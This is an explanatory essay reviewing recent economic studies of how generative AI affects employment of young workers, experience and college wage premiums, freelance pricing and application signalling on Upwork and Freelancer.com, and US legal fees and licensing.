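The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) uses unemployment insurance claims to estimate the monthly risk of unemployment in 22 broad groups of occupations. In the groups most exposed to AI, the risk began rising in early 2022 and levelled off after ChatGPT's release. Once the model allowed exposed occupations to react differently to interest rates, AI exposure after ChatGPT explained almost nothing more. The paper also uses about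 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles to show that graduates from 2021 onwards entered exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier graduates, and that this gap opened before ChatGPT's release.

This is strong evidence that AI did not start the decline. It is weaker evidence about what has happened since, because the payroll and firm studies mainly found reduced hiring, and unemployment claims mostly miss new graduates who can't find work.

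Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested the rival explanations on their own data. They compared employment growth among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, then adjusted for other differences between those occupations.

| Adjustment | Gap in employment growth (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None | −17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Remote work | −15.2 |
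| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 |
| All three | −8.0 |

Adjusting for interest rates makes almost no difference, but this may be a weak test. The adjustment relies on how occupations responded to rate changes before 2020, mostly through industries that make goods, so it may not capture how the 2022 rises affected office work. Timing is better evidence that interest rates are not the whole explanation, because the shortfall in young people's employment grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026, well after rates had peaked.

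Brynjolfsson and colleagues dispute a finding by the economists Lambert and Schindler that remote work explains much of the apparent effect of AI. They followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could on payroll records, and AI exposure still predicted a fall in the share of new hires who were young. They suspect the difference comes from the data, since Lambert and Schindler used online profiles and job advertisements.

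Adjusting for education halves the gap, and with all three adjustments the gap is no longer statistically significant. Something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, may have hurt young people in graduate jobs. Alternatively, adjusting for education may remove part of AI's own effect, if AI competes most directly with the knowledge universities teach. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the estimates with and without education as the ends of a range.

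Part of the decline was also a return to normal after the pandemic. Between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed. It then fell by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall had roughly reversed the earlier rise by late 2022, and the remaining 17 came afterwards.

*What is really happening to jobs* (2026), an overview from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, concludes that other forces plausibly drove the decline around 2022. It finds a direct effect of AI more plausible from 2024, because by then the models were much better and more firms were using them. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues added controls to an earlier version of their study, the decline for young workers was not notable until 2024.

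The size of the decline is also uncertain, because ADP's clients are not typical employers. In the ADP data, young people's employment growth between 2022 and 2024 was 13.2 points lower in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, the gap was only 2.2 points and not statistically significant. The gaps in the two sources are similar for professional, information and financial services, at 23.1 and 21.3 points. They differ most for education, health and public administration, where the survey shows young people's employment growing faster in the most exposed jobs. The 19% figure is therefore a better guide to white-collar services than to the whole economy.

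Even a large fall in this group's employment has little effect on national unemployment. Atkinson and Yamco, of the Dallas Fed, calculated that if every job lost by young people in the most exposed occupations had left someone unemployed, the US unemployment rate would be only 0.1 percentage points higher. According to SIEPR, unemployment has risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points among the most exposed fifth of workers and by 0.85 points among the least exposed fifth.

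### Codified and tacit knowledge

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that young workers have suffered most because they rely on codified knowledge, which AI readily supplies, while older workers also have tacit knowledge. To test this, they scored each occupation on both kinds of knowledge. The codified score depends on the formal education a job requires and its use of subjects such as mathematics and law. The tacit score depends on required work experience, on-the-job training and activities such as coaching others or resolving conflicts.

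Entry-level employment grew more slowly in occupations with high scores for codified knowledge, while employment of mid-career and senior workers grew faster in occupations with high scores for tacit knowledge. After adjustment for the share of workers with degrees, the first result is no longer statistically significant, but the second remains. The data therefore support the idea that experienced workers do better in jobs that depend on practice, but they can't separate a fall in the value of codified knowledge from other problems in graduate jobs.

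Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero (2026), in *Practice Makes Perfect*, looked for the same pattern in pay. They used about 656,000 responses from 2018 to June 2026 to the Current Population Survey, the main US household survey of work. They compared the quarter of occupations most exposed to AI with the least exposed quarter, and estimated how much more a worker earned for each extra year of experience, measured as time since leaving education.

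After ChatGPT, the pay return to one more year of experience in occupations exposed to AI rose by 0.26 log points for people with three years' experience (at this size, a log point is almost the same as one per cent). It did not change significantly at 15 years, and it fell by 0.12 log points at 25 years. The change turns from positive to negative at about 18 years. Added together, the yearly changes widened the pay gap between a newcomer and someone with 18 years' experience by nearly 3%, but hardly changed the gap between a newcomer and someone with 36 years' experience.

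Levy Yeyati and colleagues explain this with two opposing effects. When codified knowledge is easy to get, practical judgement becomes more valuable, and people gain judgement fastest early in their careers. But some experience is knowledge of old tools and routines, which loses value when the technology changes. That would fit Azar and colleagues' finding that older workers in junior posts had the largest estimated pay cuts, though time since leaving education is only a rough measure of practice. The results would also be misleading if employers had become choosier about which young people they hired.

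### Widening gaps without raises

Levy Yeyati and colleagues measured differences in pay between workers, so their results don't tell us whether experienced workers gained or newcomers lost. Take the earlier example of a junior on $50,000 and a senior on $80,000. If the falls that Azar and colleagues estimated for 2026 were actual pay cuts, the experience premium would change as follows:

| | Before | After | Change |
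|---|---|---|---|
| Junior pay | $50,000 | $46,250 | −7.5% |
| Senior pay | $80,000 | $78,560 | −1.8% |
| Experience premium | 60% | 70% | +10 points |

Experience appears to have become more valuable, yet both workers earn less.

Reduced hiring can also raise average pay when no individual's pay changes. Suppose juniors are a tenth of an occupation's workers and employers cut their number by 19%. If juniors earn $50,000 and seniors $80,000, average pay rises by about 0.7%, because fewer low earners remain. If seniors earn only $55,000, it rises by less than 0.2%. The difference is about half a percentage point, or a little under 0.2 points a year over three years. In Davis's estimates, the effect of one standard deviation more exposure is about 0.29 points higher at a premium of 60% than at 10%. A fall in junior hiring could therefore produce a good part of Davis's result, even if AI had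 not raised experienced workers' pay.

There is some direct evidence of pay gains. In the ADP data, starting pay for older people who changed employers rose modestly faster in exposed jobs than in other jobs, but pay for people who stayed rose more slowly in exposed jobs. Azar and colleagues found that people who list generative AI skills on their profiles have starting pay about 8–9% higher than comparable workers. Employers may be rewarding the skills, or better-paid people may be more likely to list them.

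Most of the evidence points to losses for juniors rather than gains for seniors. At the firms Hosseini and Lichtinger studied, junior employment fell while senior employment stayed on its earlier trend. Azar and colleagues found that senior pay did not rise relative to pay in less exposed jobs. Levy Yeyati and colleagues estimate an overall loss of pay that grows with exposure, which makes it more likely that the experience gap widened because newcomers fell behind.

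The studies disagree about whether junior pay fell. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no obvious relationship between exposure and starting pay for young new hires. They used payroll records, whereas Revelio estimates most starting pay from details such as job title, location and seniority. But the payroll records cover only base pay, not bonuses, overtime and shares, which matter most in highly exposed, well-paid occupations. Azar and colleagues also made the stricter comparison, between occupations in the same firm and year, and found a fall in advertised pay as well. Employers may have been slow to cut starting salaries and hired fewer people instead. For now, the fall in young people's employment in exposed jobs is better established than a fall in their pay.

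### Graduates and non-graduates

The gap between graduates' and non-graduates' pay in the US has narrowed since 2022. The college wage premium fell from 0.626 in 2022 to 0.575 in 2026, according to the abstract of a separate paper by Azar and two co-authors, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *The College Wage Premium in the Generative AI Era*. If these are differences in the logarithm of pay, as is usual in such studies, graduates went from earning about 87% more than non-graduates to about 78% more. Azar and his co-authors attribute the drop to the first sustained fall in relative demand for graduates in a series that goes back to 1914.

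By 2026, going from no AI exposure to full exposure was associated with a change of −0.086 in pay. Azar and his co-authors multiplied this by the difference in average exposure between graduates and non-graduates, who work in less exposed occupations, and found that it accounts for about 28% of the fall in the premium. Since the premium fell by 0.051, AI's part is about 0.014, which implies that graduates' average exposure is about 0.17 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. They describe the patterns as noncausal, so AI's share is 28% only if exposure caused the slower wage growth, and even then the other 72% needs another explanation.

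This calculation counts only the difference between occupations, but Levy Yeyati and colleagues also found a change within them. In exposed occupations, the return to an extra year of schooling fell by 0.55 log points relative to less exposed ones, from an initial 7.5 or so. For someone with four more years of education than a colleague, that reduces their pay advantage by about 2.2 log points.

In their model, a worker's codified knowledge and the AI's add together. If a worker has 10 units and no AI, one more unit increases the total by 10%. If AI supplies another 30 units, one more unit from the worker increases it by only 2.5%. The worker may produce and earn more than before, but an extra year of study makes less difference.

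Levy Yeyati and colleagues cite a paper by Absawy that used the same survey but found a rising education premium. They suggest that a change in how the survey records high earnings may explain Absawy's result. Until March 2023, the survey recorded weekly pay above $2,884.61 as that amount. It then began to phase in recording the average pay of top earners instead, so recorded pay jumped for many well-paid graduates whose actual pay had not changed. The cap affected 11.5% of responses in highly exposed occupations and 0.7% in the least exposed. Levy Yeyati and colleagues adjusted for the change. If Azar and his co-authors did not, the college premium may have fallen more than they report.

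The college wage premium had stopped growing long before ChatGPT. *What happened to the college wage premium* (McKay, 2025) describes a large rise in the 1980s and 1990s followed by stagnation. According to the Cleveland Fed (2025), the premium peaked at more than 100% around 2000 and has since fallen to 90%, while the supply of graduates grew quickly. *The Skill Premium in Times of Rapid Technological Change* offers an explanation that does not involve AI. In its model, graduates are better at learning new technologies, but other workers can use those technologies once they are standardised. Invention slowed in the 2000s, so the premium in the model starts to fall in the 2010s. This could explain a slow decline, but probably not a sharp drop after 2022.

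Codified knowledge can still be valuable when the premium for it falls. Frank and colleagues used millions of university syllabuses to estimate how much of each graduate's education covered material that language models can handle. After ChatGPT's release, graduates who had studied more of this material found their first jobs faster, and they earned more if they entered highly exposed occupations. The salaries are Revelio's estimates and the syllabuses date from 2017 or earlier, but the result gives students no reason to avoid a subject just because AI can do much of it.

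## Freelance markets: reputation, price and written applications

Freelance platforms show more directly than payrolls what clients will pay for. On Upwork and Freelancer.com, two of the largest, clients compare freelancers' qualifications, reviews and prices, usually hire for a single task, and choose again for the next one. Most jobs have a clear product, such as a translation or a website, so a client can switch to AI or a cheaper freelancer faster than an employer can reorganise a department.

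AI could hurt the best freelancers by improving weaker freelancers' work until the best are hardly worth paying extra for. It could also hurt them by letting everyone write a good application, so clients can no longer tell who is best.

### When weaker workers catch up

Commoditisation occurs when buyers come to treat sellers as interchangeable and choose mainly on price. Suppose a client values a strong copywriter's text at $300 and a weak one's at $180, and weak copywriters charge $100. The strong copywriter can charge up to $220 before the client gets a better deal from a weak one. If AI raises the value of the weak copywriter's text to $290 and the strong one's to $330, and weak copywriters still charge $100, that limit falls by more than a third, to $140, even though both now produce better work.

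*The Commoditization of Labor* (Fukui, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2026) models a similar effect inside firms. When a firm standardises its tasks, output depends less on who does them. Workers become more productive, but the firm can replace them more easily, so they lose bargaining power and their wages can fall. *Discussion of "The Commoditization of Labor"* (Kim, 2026) summarises one calculation in which very large firms raise their standardisation from 0.5 to 0.63 on the model's scale. Their output per worker rises by more than 25%, while the premium they pay over small firms falls from 50% to 30%.

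AI will have this effect only if it helps weaker workers most. In *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, Siddiq and Zhang (2026) cite several experiments in which it did and look for the consequences on Upwork.

### Profiles and prices on Upwork

Siddiq and Zhang started with the 201,857 profiles that a search of Upwork could find in March 2026. They kept 49,610 people who had started a contract in 2022 and listed a line of work. These people account for 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026.

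The study sorts what a client can see into four groups: self-presentation (title, description and skill tags), credentials (education, past jobs and portfolio), reputation (earlier contracts, ratings, written feedback and badges) and price (the hourly rate on the profile). Siddiq and Zhang call the first three groups signals of human capital, the economists' term for the knowledge and skills that make a worker productive.

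A language model turned the text in each of the first three groups into 384 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings got similar numbers. For each quarter, a regression used these numbers, along with prices, ratings and other details, to predict how many contracts each person would win. The regressions typically explained about a third of the variation.

Siddiq and Zhang used Shapley values, a method from game theory, to divide each prediction among the four groups. A group's Shapley value is the average change in the prediction when that group is added to the regression, across all possible orders of adding the four groups.

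In a simpler case with only reputation and price, suppose the average freelancer wins 2 contracts, and the prediction for one person is 3 from reputation alone, 2.5 from price alone and 4 from both. Reputation adds 1 if it comes first (3 − 2) and 1.5 if it comes second (4 − 2.5), so its value is the average of the two, 1.25. The same calculation gives price a value of 0.75. The two values add up to 2, the difference between this person's prediction and the average freelancer's contracts.

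Siddiq and Zhang call this value the group's importance. The table shows how it changed in translation, the kind of work most exposed to AI, after ChatGPT was released. The changes are relative to work with no AI exposure.

| | Whole period since ChatGPT | April 2025 to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts won | −7.0% | −9.6% |
| Importance of self-presentation | −2.8% | −3.9% |
| Importance of credentials | −2.4% | −3.2% |
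| Importance of reputation | −2.9% | −3.5% |
| All three human-capital signals | −7.8% | −10.1% |
| Importance of price | +1.1% | +1.8% |

These percentages are changes in predicted contracts (strictly, in contracts plus one, because over half of freelancers' quarterly counts were zero). They do not mean that clients read profiles 7.8% less carefully. The four values add up to predicted demand, so at least one must fall when translators lose work. Profile text also indicates a freelancer's occupation, so if half the clients for translation disappeared, the word "translator" would predict fewer contracts even if the remaining clients read profiles as carefully as before.

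Siddiq and Zhang put most weight on the rise in the importance of price, which went against the general fall. But each quarter's regression pools all kinds of work. If cheap freelancers began winning a larger share of jobs across the platform, the importance of price would rise in any kind of work with below-average rates, whether or not AI had changed that work.

They therefore looked for commoditisation more directly, by splitting freelancers into halves by how much their profiles had raised predicted demand before ChatGPT. The gap in contracts between the two halves then narrowed by 6.2% more in the most exposed work than in unexposed work, and by 10.3% more in the last year of data. When they split freelancers by hourly rate instead, demand moved towards the cheaper half by 3.2% over the whole period, which was not statistically significant, and by 7.9% in the last year, which was.

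These estimates are less precise than they look, because exposure varies among 102 kinds of work rather than among 49,610 people. As a check, Siddiq and Zhang shuffled the exposure scores among the kinds of work 2,000 times. About 35% of the shuffles produced a change in the profile gap at least as large as the real one, and 41% did so for the price gap. For the last year, the figures were 17% and 12%. Only 0.5% of shuffles matched both of the last year's results at once, so the evidence for commoditisation depends on the two patterns appearing together and comes mostly from recent data.

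Siddiq and Zhang saw each profile only once, in March 2026, which causes further problems. The data leave out people who closed their accounts and anyone who joined after 2022. If someone rewrote their profile or cut their rate after losing clients, the new profile or rate is used for every period. This matters less for reputation, which Siddiq and Zhang reconstructed for each quarter from dated contracts and feedback. Rates also seem fairly stable, since the 2026 profile rates correlated at 0.85 with actual hourly pay before ChatGPT.

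The exposure scores are out of date too. They estimate the share of tasks on which a language model alone could at least halve the time needed: 0.8 for translation, 0.05 for back-end software development and zero for graphic design. Image generators and coding agents have since made the last two implausible. If AI has also commoditised design and programming, comparing them with translation understates the effect.

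### Whether the best freelancers lost most

Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024) studied about 80,000 Upwork freelancers from January 2022 to April 2023 in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*. After ChatGPT's release, writers, editors and proofreaders took 2% fewer jobs a month and earned 5.2% less, relative to freelancers in less affected work. Designers and illustrators had almost identical losses after image generators arrived in 2022. The 2% probably understates the loss of writing work, because the statistical method shrinks changes when most monthly totals are zero. A writer's chance of starting any new job in a given month fell by 1.2 percentage points, or about a tenth.

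The paper also suggests that successful freelancers lost more than others. It reports that writers lost an extra 0.5% of jobs and 1.7% of income for every 1% increase in past earnings. INFORMS, the journal's publisher, repeats those figures in a press release, *Generative AI Is Upending Freelance Work* (2025). The figures can't be right as written, because they imply that someone who had earned twice as much as a colleague had an extra fall of about 30% in jobs and 70% in income, when the average falls were 2% and 5.2%.

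The two figures have standard errors of 0.002 and 0.009, which suggests that they are really coefficients of −0.005 and −0.017 on the logarithm of past earnings. If so, a freelancer with twice the past earnings of another had an extra loss of only about 0.35% of jobs and 1.2% of income.

Even these small differences are uncertain. Hui and colleagues call the evidence suggestive and report that many of their comparisons by freelancer quality were not statistically significant. *Is generative AI a job killer?*, a later Brookings summary by the same researchers, states more confidently that skilled freelancers lost most. The original study better supports the conclusion that a strong record gave no visible protection.

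Commoditisation is one possible reason. The Brookings summary suggests that clients see less reason to pay extra for a high reputation when less experienced freelancers can produce similar work with AI. Hui and colleagues also found that better freelancers charged more and did not cut their prices significantly, so clients could save most by replacing them.

In the payroll data, by contrast, employment fell among young workers but held up among older ones. A salaried job usually combines many tasks, including some that depend on knowing the firm and its people. A freelancer who sells a finished text has less of that knowledge to rely on.

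More encouragingly, Upwork (2026) reports that freelancers who do AI work on its platform earn 34% more per hour than those who don't use AI. Upwork makes money when clients hire freelancers through its site, and it used a language model to decide which jobs counted as AI work. The figure also compares different people, who may have earned different amounts before AI.

Suppose developers charge $60 an hour and writers $30, whether or not they use AI. If developers make up 60% of the freelancers who do AI work and 20% of those who don't, and the rest are writers, those who do AI work average $48 an hour and the others $36. Freelancers who do AI work then earn 33% more on average, even though AI has not raised anyone's pay.

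The same report has some signs of commoditisation. In generative AI and creative production, freelancers started 90% more contracts than a year earlier but earned 13% less per contract. Their total earnings from this work therefore rose by about 65%. Earnings per contract could also have fallen because the jobs got smaller. Freelancers doing more complex work with AI earned 45% more than a year earlier. Upwork attributes this increase to demand for judgement, but the report does not separate that effect from changes in who does the work.

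### Why a costly application can reveal ability

Clients will pay more for better freelancers only if they can tell which ones are better. When buyers cannot see quality directly, they can infer it from a signal, which is something hard to fake. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence showed that a signal can work even if it is useless in itself, as long as it is easier for more able people to produce. Economists have mostly applied the idea to education, but it also fits a letter that a freelancer tailors to a client's job description.

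Suppose half the freelancers in a market are strong and do work worth $200 to a client, and half are weak and do work worth $100. Clients compete for freelancers, so they pay whatever they expect the work to be worth. Strong freelancers quickly understand what a client needs, so tailoring their letters costs them $30 in time and effort for each job they win, compared with $120 for weak freelancers.

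| | Strong freelancer | Weak freelancer |
|---|---|---|
| Tailors letters, is paid $200 | $170 after costs | $80 after costs |
| Sends generic letters, is paid $100 | $100 | $100 |
| Everyone tailors for free, all are paid $150 | $150 | $150 |

If tailoring a letter costs strong freelancers less than the $100 it adds to their pay, and costs weak ones more, only strong freelancers gain by tailoring. Clients are then right to believe that a tailored letter comes from a strong freelancer. If a writing tool cut the weak freelancers' cost to $90, clients could no longer rely on this, because weak freelancers could also gain $10 by tailoring.

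If AI lets freelancers tailor their application letters without effort, they all do it. Clients then can't tell strong applicants from weak ones, so they pay the average value of $150. Weak freelancers gain $50 and strong ones lose $20. Together they are better off because nobody spends time writing letters any more.

The market suffers if strong freelancers can earn more elsewhere. If another job would pay them $160, they stay in the freelance market when it pays $170 but leave when it pays $150. Clients then find only weak freelancers, and pay falls to $100.

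### Applications before and after ChatGPT

Galdin and Silbert (2025) tested this theory in *Making Talk Cheap*, using 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 small coding jobs on Freelancer.com from January 2021 to July 2024. A language model gave each letter in a large sample a score out of 18, based on criteria such as whether the applicant had read the job description and understood how complex the task was. Tailoring to the job counted double, and letters copied from the applicant's earlier applications got no credit for it.

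Before ChatGPT, freelancers spent an average of about a minute and a half on an application. Even that could deter some people from applying, because the average job attracted 29 applications. If every job had been filled, freelancers would still have spent about 43 minutes writing applications for each job won. The same freelancer tailored applications better when they spent longer on them. Among freelancers who were hired, those who had spent longer on their applications were also more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating.

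Tailoring a letter one standard deviation better improved an applicant's chances with employers as much as lowering their bid by about $26, when the average bid was $149. In applications from late March 2024 onwards, the same improvement helped only as much as lowering the bid by about $15. Letters from the platform's own AI tool scored 11.9 for tailoring on average, against 5.2 for letters before ChatGPT. Among the AI-written letters, the ones that took longest tended to score lowest. Tailoring no longer predicted whether a freelancer would do the job well, though time spent on the application still did.

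To separate the loss of signalling from other effects AI may have had on the market, Galdin and Silbert simulated the market before ChatGPT with no signalling and everything else unchanged. Employers in the simulation hired freelancers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those from the bottom fifth 14% more often. The average winning bid fell by 5%, from $108 to $103. The hiring rate of the most able freelancers fell by 24% if their costs were high and by 15% if their costs were low.

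More able freelancers tended to have higher costs, so when employers relied more on price, they tended to choose less able ones. Employers as a group were no worse off, because lower pay made up for poorer work, but freelancers as a group lost 4% of their gains from the market.

The simulation is an extreme case, because tailoring letters still had some value in 2024 and real employers can interview applicants or set them a trial task. "Ability" in the model also means only the part that employers could once infer from letters. This may help explain why traits such as reputation and country account for only about 3% of the differences in ability.

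In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2026) examined what happened in the real market when Freelancer.com launched its writing tool in April 2023. They used 5.8 million applications for jobs in internet marketing and PHP, a programming language for websites, and measured how well each letter was tailored to the job post by the distinctive words the two shared. Using the tool raised tailoring by 1.3 standard deviations. Access to it most helped people who had previously written generic letters.

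After the tool's launch, the link between tailoring and callbacks (private messages from an employer to an applicant) was 52% weaker, and tailoring was no longer detectably linked to job offers. Employers who had hired on the site in the previous three months reduced their reliance on tailoring by about half, and others by just over a quarter. The link with callbacks also weakened by 36% for letters written without the tool. Employers could not see who had used it, so people who wrote their own letters lost some of the benefit of tailoring them. A reliable certificate of human authorship might have preserved that benefit.

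Employers gave more weight to work histories instead. The link between a freelancer's reputation score and callbacks grew 22% stronger, though the link with job offers did not change. Employers did not become more sensitive to price. Hiring rates, winning bids and completion rates stayed about the same, perhaps because work histories made up for the information lost from letters. The data end five months after the launch, so they may miss slower changes.

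Human effort still seemed to help. Freelancers sent more than three-quarters of the AI-written letters within a minute of opening the tool. When a freelancer spent about three minutes longer on one letter than on another, their chance of an offer was 0.29 percentage points higher (the average chance was 0.44%). Editing may have improved the letters, or freelancers may edit more when a job suits them.

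In theory, AI could also make expertise easier to recognise if experts know what to ask for and which errors to remove, and so improve their applications more than other people do. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026) studied this question in hiring and start-up investment. In its model, AI can increase or reduce evaluators' mistakes, depending on how much it improves experts' applications and pitches compared with non-experts'. In the experiments, AI made evaluators 4–9% worse at telling skilled candidates from less qualified ones, according to Columbia Business School. This loss is much smaller than the halving of the link between tailoring and callbacks, but employers can still judge applicants fairly well from other evidence when letters become far less informative.

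### Whether work histories gained or lost value

Both Freelancer.com studies found that employers began relying more on track records. Galdin and Silbert estimate that employers valued one additional standard deviation of reputation as much as a $28 lower bid before ChatGPT and a $46 lower bid in 2024. On Upwork, however, Siddiq and Zhang found that reputation became less important in work exposed to AI.

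These findings could both be right, because AI can affect the value of reviews in opposite ways. If employers can no longer tell from letters who is good, they have more reason to read reviews. But if AI makes almost everyone's work good enough, it matters less who is best, and both reviews and letters lose value. The dates fit a shift from the first effect to the second. The Freelancer.com data end in September 2023 and July 2024, when AI could write a good letter but do much less of a coding job than it can now. Siddiq and Zhang's largest effects come from the year to March 2026.

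The studies also measure different things. Galdin and Silbert compared people who had applied for the same job, whereas Siddiq and Zhang's measure of importance falls when a whole line of work loses clients. Suppose a translator with many reviews used to win 10 contracts while one with few reviews won 5, and they now win 7 and 2. Reviews now matter more to who gets the work, because the first translator wins 3.5 times as many contracts as the second, up from twice as many. But a translator with many reviews can now expect 7 contracts instead of 10.

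The Freelancer.com studies cover jobs that Siddiq and Zhang treat as less exposed. They give exposure scores of 0.02 to digital marketing, 0.05 to back-end development and 0.31 to web development, compared with 0.8 for translation. If employers of programmers and marketers began to rely more on reviews, reviews would appear to become less important for translators by comparison, even if translators' clients had not changed.

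This would not explain why the gap between freelancers with strong and weak profiles narrowed more in work exposed to AI. But Siddiq and Zhang defined a strong profile by a combination of all three human-capital signals, so reviews could have kept their value while credentials and self-presentation lost theirs. The shuffling test also leaves some doubt about whether AI narrowed the gap.

Freelancer.com's layout may have exaggerated the rise in reputation's value. The site lists applicants mainly in order of reputation, and the average number of applications per job in Galdin and Silbert's data rose from 29 to 63. Employers with more letters to read may have stopped nearer the top of the list. This explanation fits Cui and colleagues' results less well, because they found no large increase in applications after the tool's launch.

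The findings on price conflict less than they first appear to. Neither Freelancer.com study found that employers had become more sensitive to price, but both datasets end before the year to March 2026, when the move towards cheaper freelancers on Upwork first became statistically significant.

Which effect is stronger matters most to newcomers. Galdin and Silbert estimate that before ChatGPT, employers on Freelancer.com were already willing to pay about $87 more for a highly rated freelancer than for an otherwise similar one who had never won a job there. If employers rely even more on work histories, a first job becomes harder to get. If they mainly compare prices, newcomers can compete by charging less, but they may never be able to charge much more, even after they build a reputation.

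## Fees for lawyers, auditors and consultants

Clients can't replace lawyers and auditors with AI as freely as Upwork clients can replace translators, because the law reserves much of the work for licensed professionals. Consultants need no licence, so their fees give some idea of how AI affects the price of expensive advice without that protection.

### What a fee buys besides an answer

Even if an AI system could check accounts as well as an auditor, a company legally required to have an audit would still need to hire an auditor. Only a registered auditor may sign the report, and lenders and investors who have never met the auditor rely on that signature. It gives them some assurance because careless auditors can be sued and lose the right to practise. Lawyers also charge for work they are licensed to do, such as representing clients in court, and they too are liable for negligence. Both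 professions usually carry insurance that can pay a successful claim. This protection matters most when clients cannot judge the advice for themselves.

Lawyers who accept liability for their mistakes can charge more than AI, but insurance may take all of the extra fee. Suppose AI reviews a contract for $4 and has a 1 in 500 chance of missing a mistake that costs the client $100,000. The average loss is $200, so the review costs the client $204 on average. A lawyer who is no more accurate but promises full compensation could also charge $204, but $200 of that would go on insurance, leaving $4, the same as the AI's price. If the lawyer missed half as many mistakes, insurance would cost $100, leaving $104 for the work. In practice, clients recover less than their full loss because they usually have to prove negligence.

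### How a licence limits competition

The exams, fees and years of study required for a license keep some people out of an occupation, which reduces competition and raises pay for those who get in. Kleiner and Soltas (2022), in *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, estimated the effect using occupations that some states license and others do not. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *The negative value of a job license*, they found that licensing raises average wages by 15% and hours per worker by 3%, and reduces employment by 29%. The average remaining worker therefore earns about 18% more, but total earnings in the occupation fall by about 16%.

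Every state licenses lawyers, so the estimate does not cover them. Licensed workers' gains make up for only 60% of what it costs them to get a licence, so the estimate also doesn't mean that they are 15% better off. Buyers value licensed work more highly, and Kleiner and Soltas estimate that this offsets 80% of the rise in prices. If AI made unlicensed workers as good as licensed ones, buyers would lose most of that benefit and might still have to pay the higher prices.

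In the earlier example of a report, a client would pay an expert no more than $27 for judgement that AI could supply at that price. If only a licensed expert may do the work, the client can't use AI instead, so the $27 limit no longer applies. Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, argue that this could happen in law. Rules against practising law without a licence, and restrictions on which businesses can offer legal services, may prevent consumers from using AI for legal work it can do.

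But a licence doesn't protect experts from competition with one another. Suppose 100 lawyers can each prepare 500 filings a year, and clients need 50,000. If AI lets each lawyer prepare 1,000, half their capacity is idle unless demand grows, and any of them can win work by cutting fees. Fees then stay high only if clients find it hard to compare lawyers or to switch. Lawmakers can also change who may do the work, for instance by licensing people with less training to handle simpler cases, as they have with nurse practitioners in medicine.

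### Legal rates in 2025 and 2026

A US law firm's standard rate is its list price for an hour's work, and its worked rate is the price it negotiates with a client. The firm usually collects less than the worked rate because it writes off some hours and clients refuse to pay for others.

Thomson Reuters' *2026 Report on the State of the US Legal Market* (2026) uses financial results from 184 firms. In 2025 their worked rates rose by 7.3%, and demand, measured in billable hours, rose by 2.5%. Together these imply that fees grew by about 10%, roughly three-quarters of it from higher rates. The average firm's profit rose by 13%.

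Law firms' rates kept rising in 2026. Thomson Reuters Institute's *Law Firm Financial Index* (2026) reports that first-quarter rates were 7.0% higher than a year earlier across all firms and 9.8% higher at the Am Law 100, the 100 US firms with the highest revenue. Arvizu's *Q2 2026 LFFI analysis* (2026) reports that the increase across all firms was 7.1% in the second quarter.

Thomson Reuters sells research and workflow software to law firms, so surveys by banks are a useful check. Citigroup found that rates rose 9.6% in the first nine months of 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *Law Firms Eye Mergers Amid Modest Demand, Citi Finds*, 2025). A Wells Fargo survey found that standard rates also rose 9.6% over the whole of 2025, after rising 9.1% in 2024 (ABA Journal, *Revenue, billing rates and demand all up at law firms in 2025*).

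Clients did not pay all of these increases promptly. *Biglaw Is Riding The AI Boom To A Record First Half* (Rubino, 2026) reports from Wells Fargo's next survey that standard rates rose by more than 10% in the first half of 2026, but the rates firms realised rose by only 7.3%, down from 9% a year earlier. Most of the difference came from unbilled or unpaid work, and a little came from discounts. *Law Firms in Texas ‘Off to a Very Strong Start’* (Curriden, 2026) reports that local firms in Texas raised rates by 10.3% with little resistance from clients, but their revenue fell by 4% as unbilled and unpaid work accumulated.

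Law firms' worked rates rose by 7.4% between the first half of 2024 and the first half of 2025, but clients' average spending per hour fell, according to Thomson Reuters' *Law firm rates in 2026* (2025). Companies with revenue over $10 billion paid 12.2% less per partner hour and 7.0% less per associate hour (associates rank below partners). Thomson Reuters suggests that clients were moving work to cheaper firms, some of which charge 40% less than the largest ones.

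The shift to cheaper firms would have had to be very large. If a company bought all its legal work from the largest firms and every rate rose by 7.4%, it would have to move about 17% of its hours to firms charging 40% less to keep its average cost per hour level, and about 46% to cut that average by 12.2%. Yet total hours at the Am Law 100 grew slightly in 2025. Large companies may also have used firms outside the survey or hired outside firms for cheaper kinds of work. By early 2026 the shift was less clear, since Thomson Reuters Institute found that demand grew more slowly at midsize firms than at the 200 largest.

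### Associates' rates at lower-ranked firms

Wolters Kluwer's *LegalVIEW Insights 2026-2* (2026) uses a database of more than $230 billion in invoices that clients received. Wolters Kluwer also has a commercial interest, since it sells software for managing legal spending. ComplexDiscovery's *One benchmark, three directions* (2026), an article in the legal trade press, describes the results for the first three months of 2026, when the average rate for corporate work was up 9.9%, to $936 an hour. At firms ranked 151 to 200 by revenue, however, associates' average rate fell 10.2%, from $434 to $390.

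The invoice report offers three possible reasons: staff turnover at lower-ranked firms, harder bargaining by clients, and an early effect of AI on the price of standardised work. It does not rank them, because invoices record the price of an hour but not which tasks AI did. If newer associates replaced experienced ones, for example, the average rate could fall without any individual's rate changing.

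A smaller decline looks more like an effect of AI. Rates for general drafting and review in information technology matters, which the report associates with generative AI use, fell by 2.1%, while rates for information technology matters as a whole rose by 14.5%. AI would produce this pattern if it lowered the price of routine drafting without affecting the price of other work.

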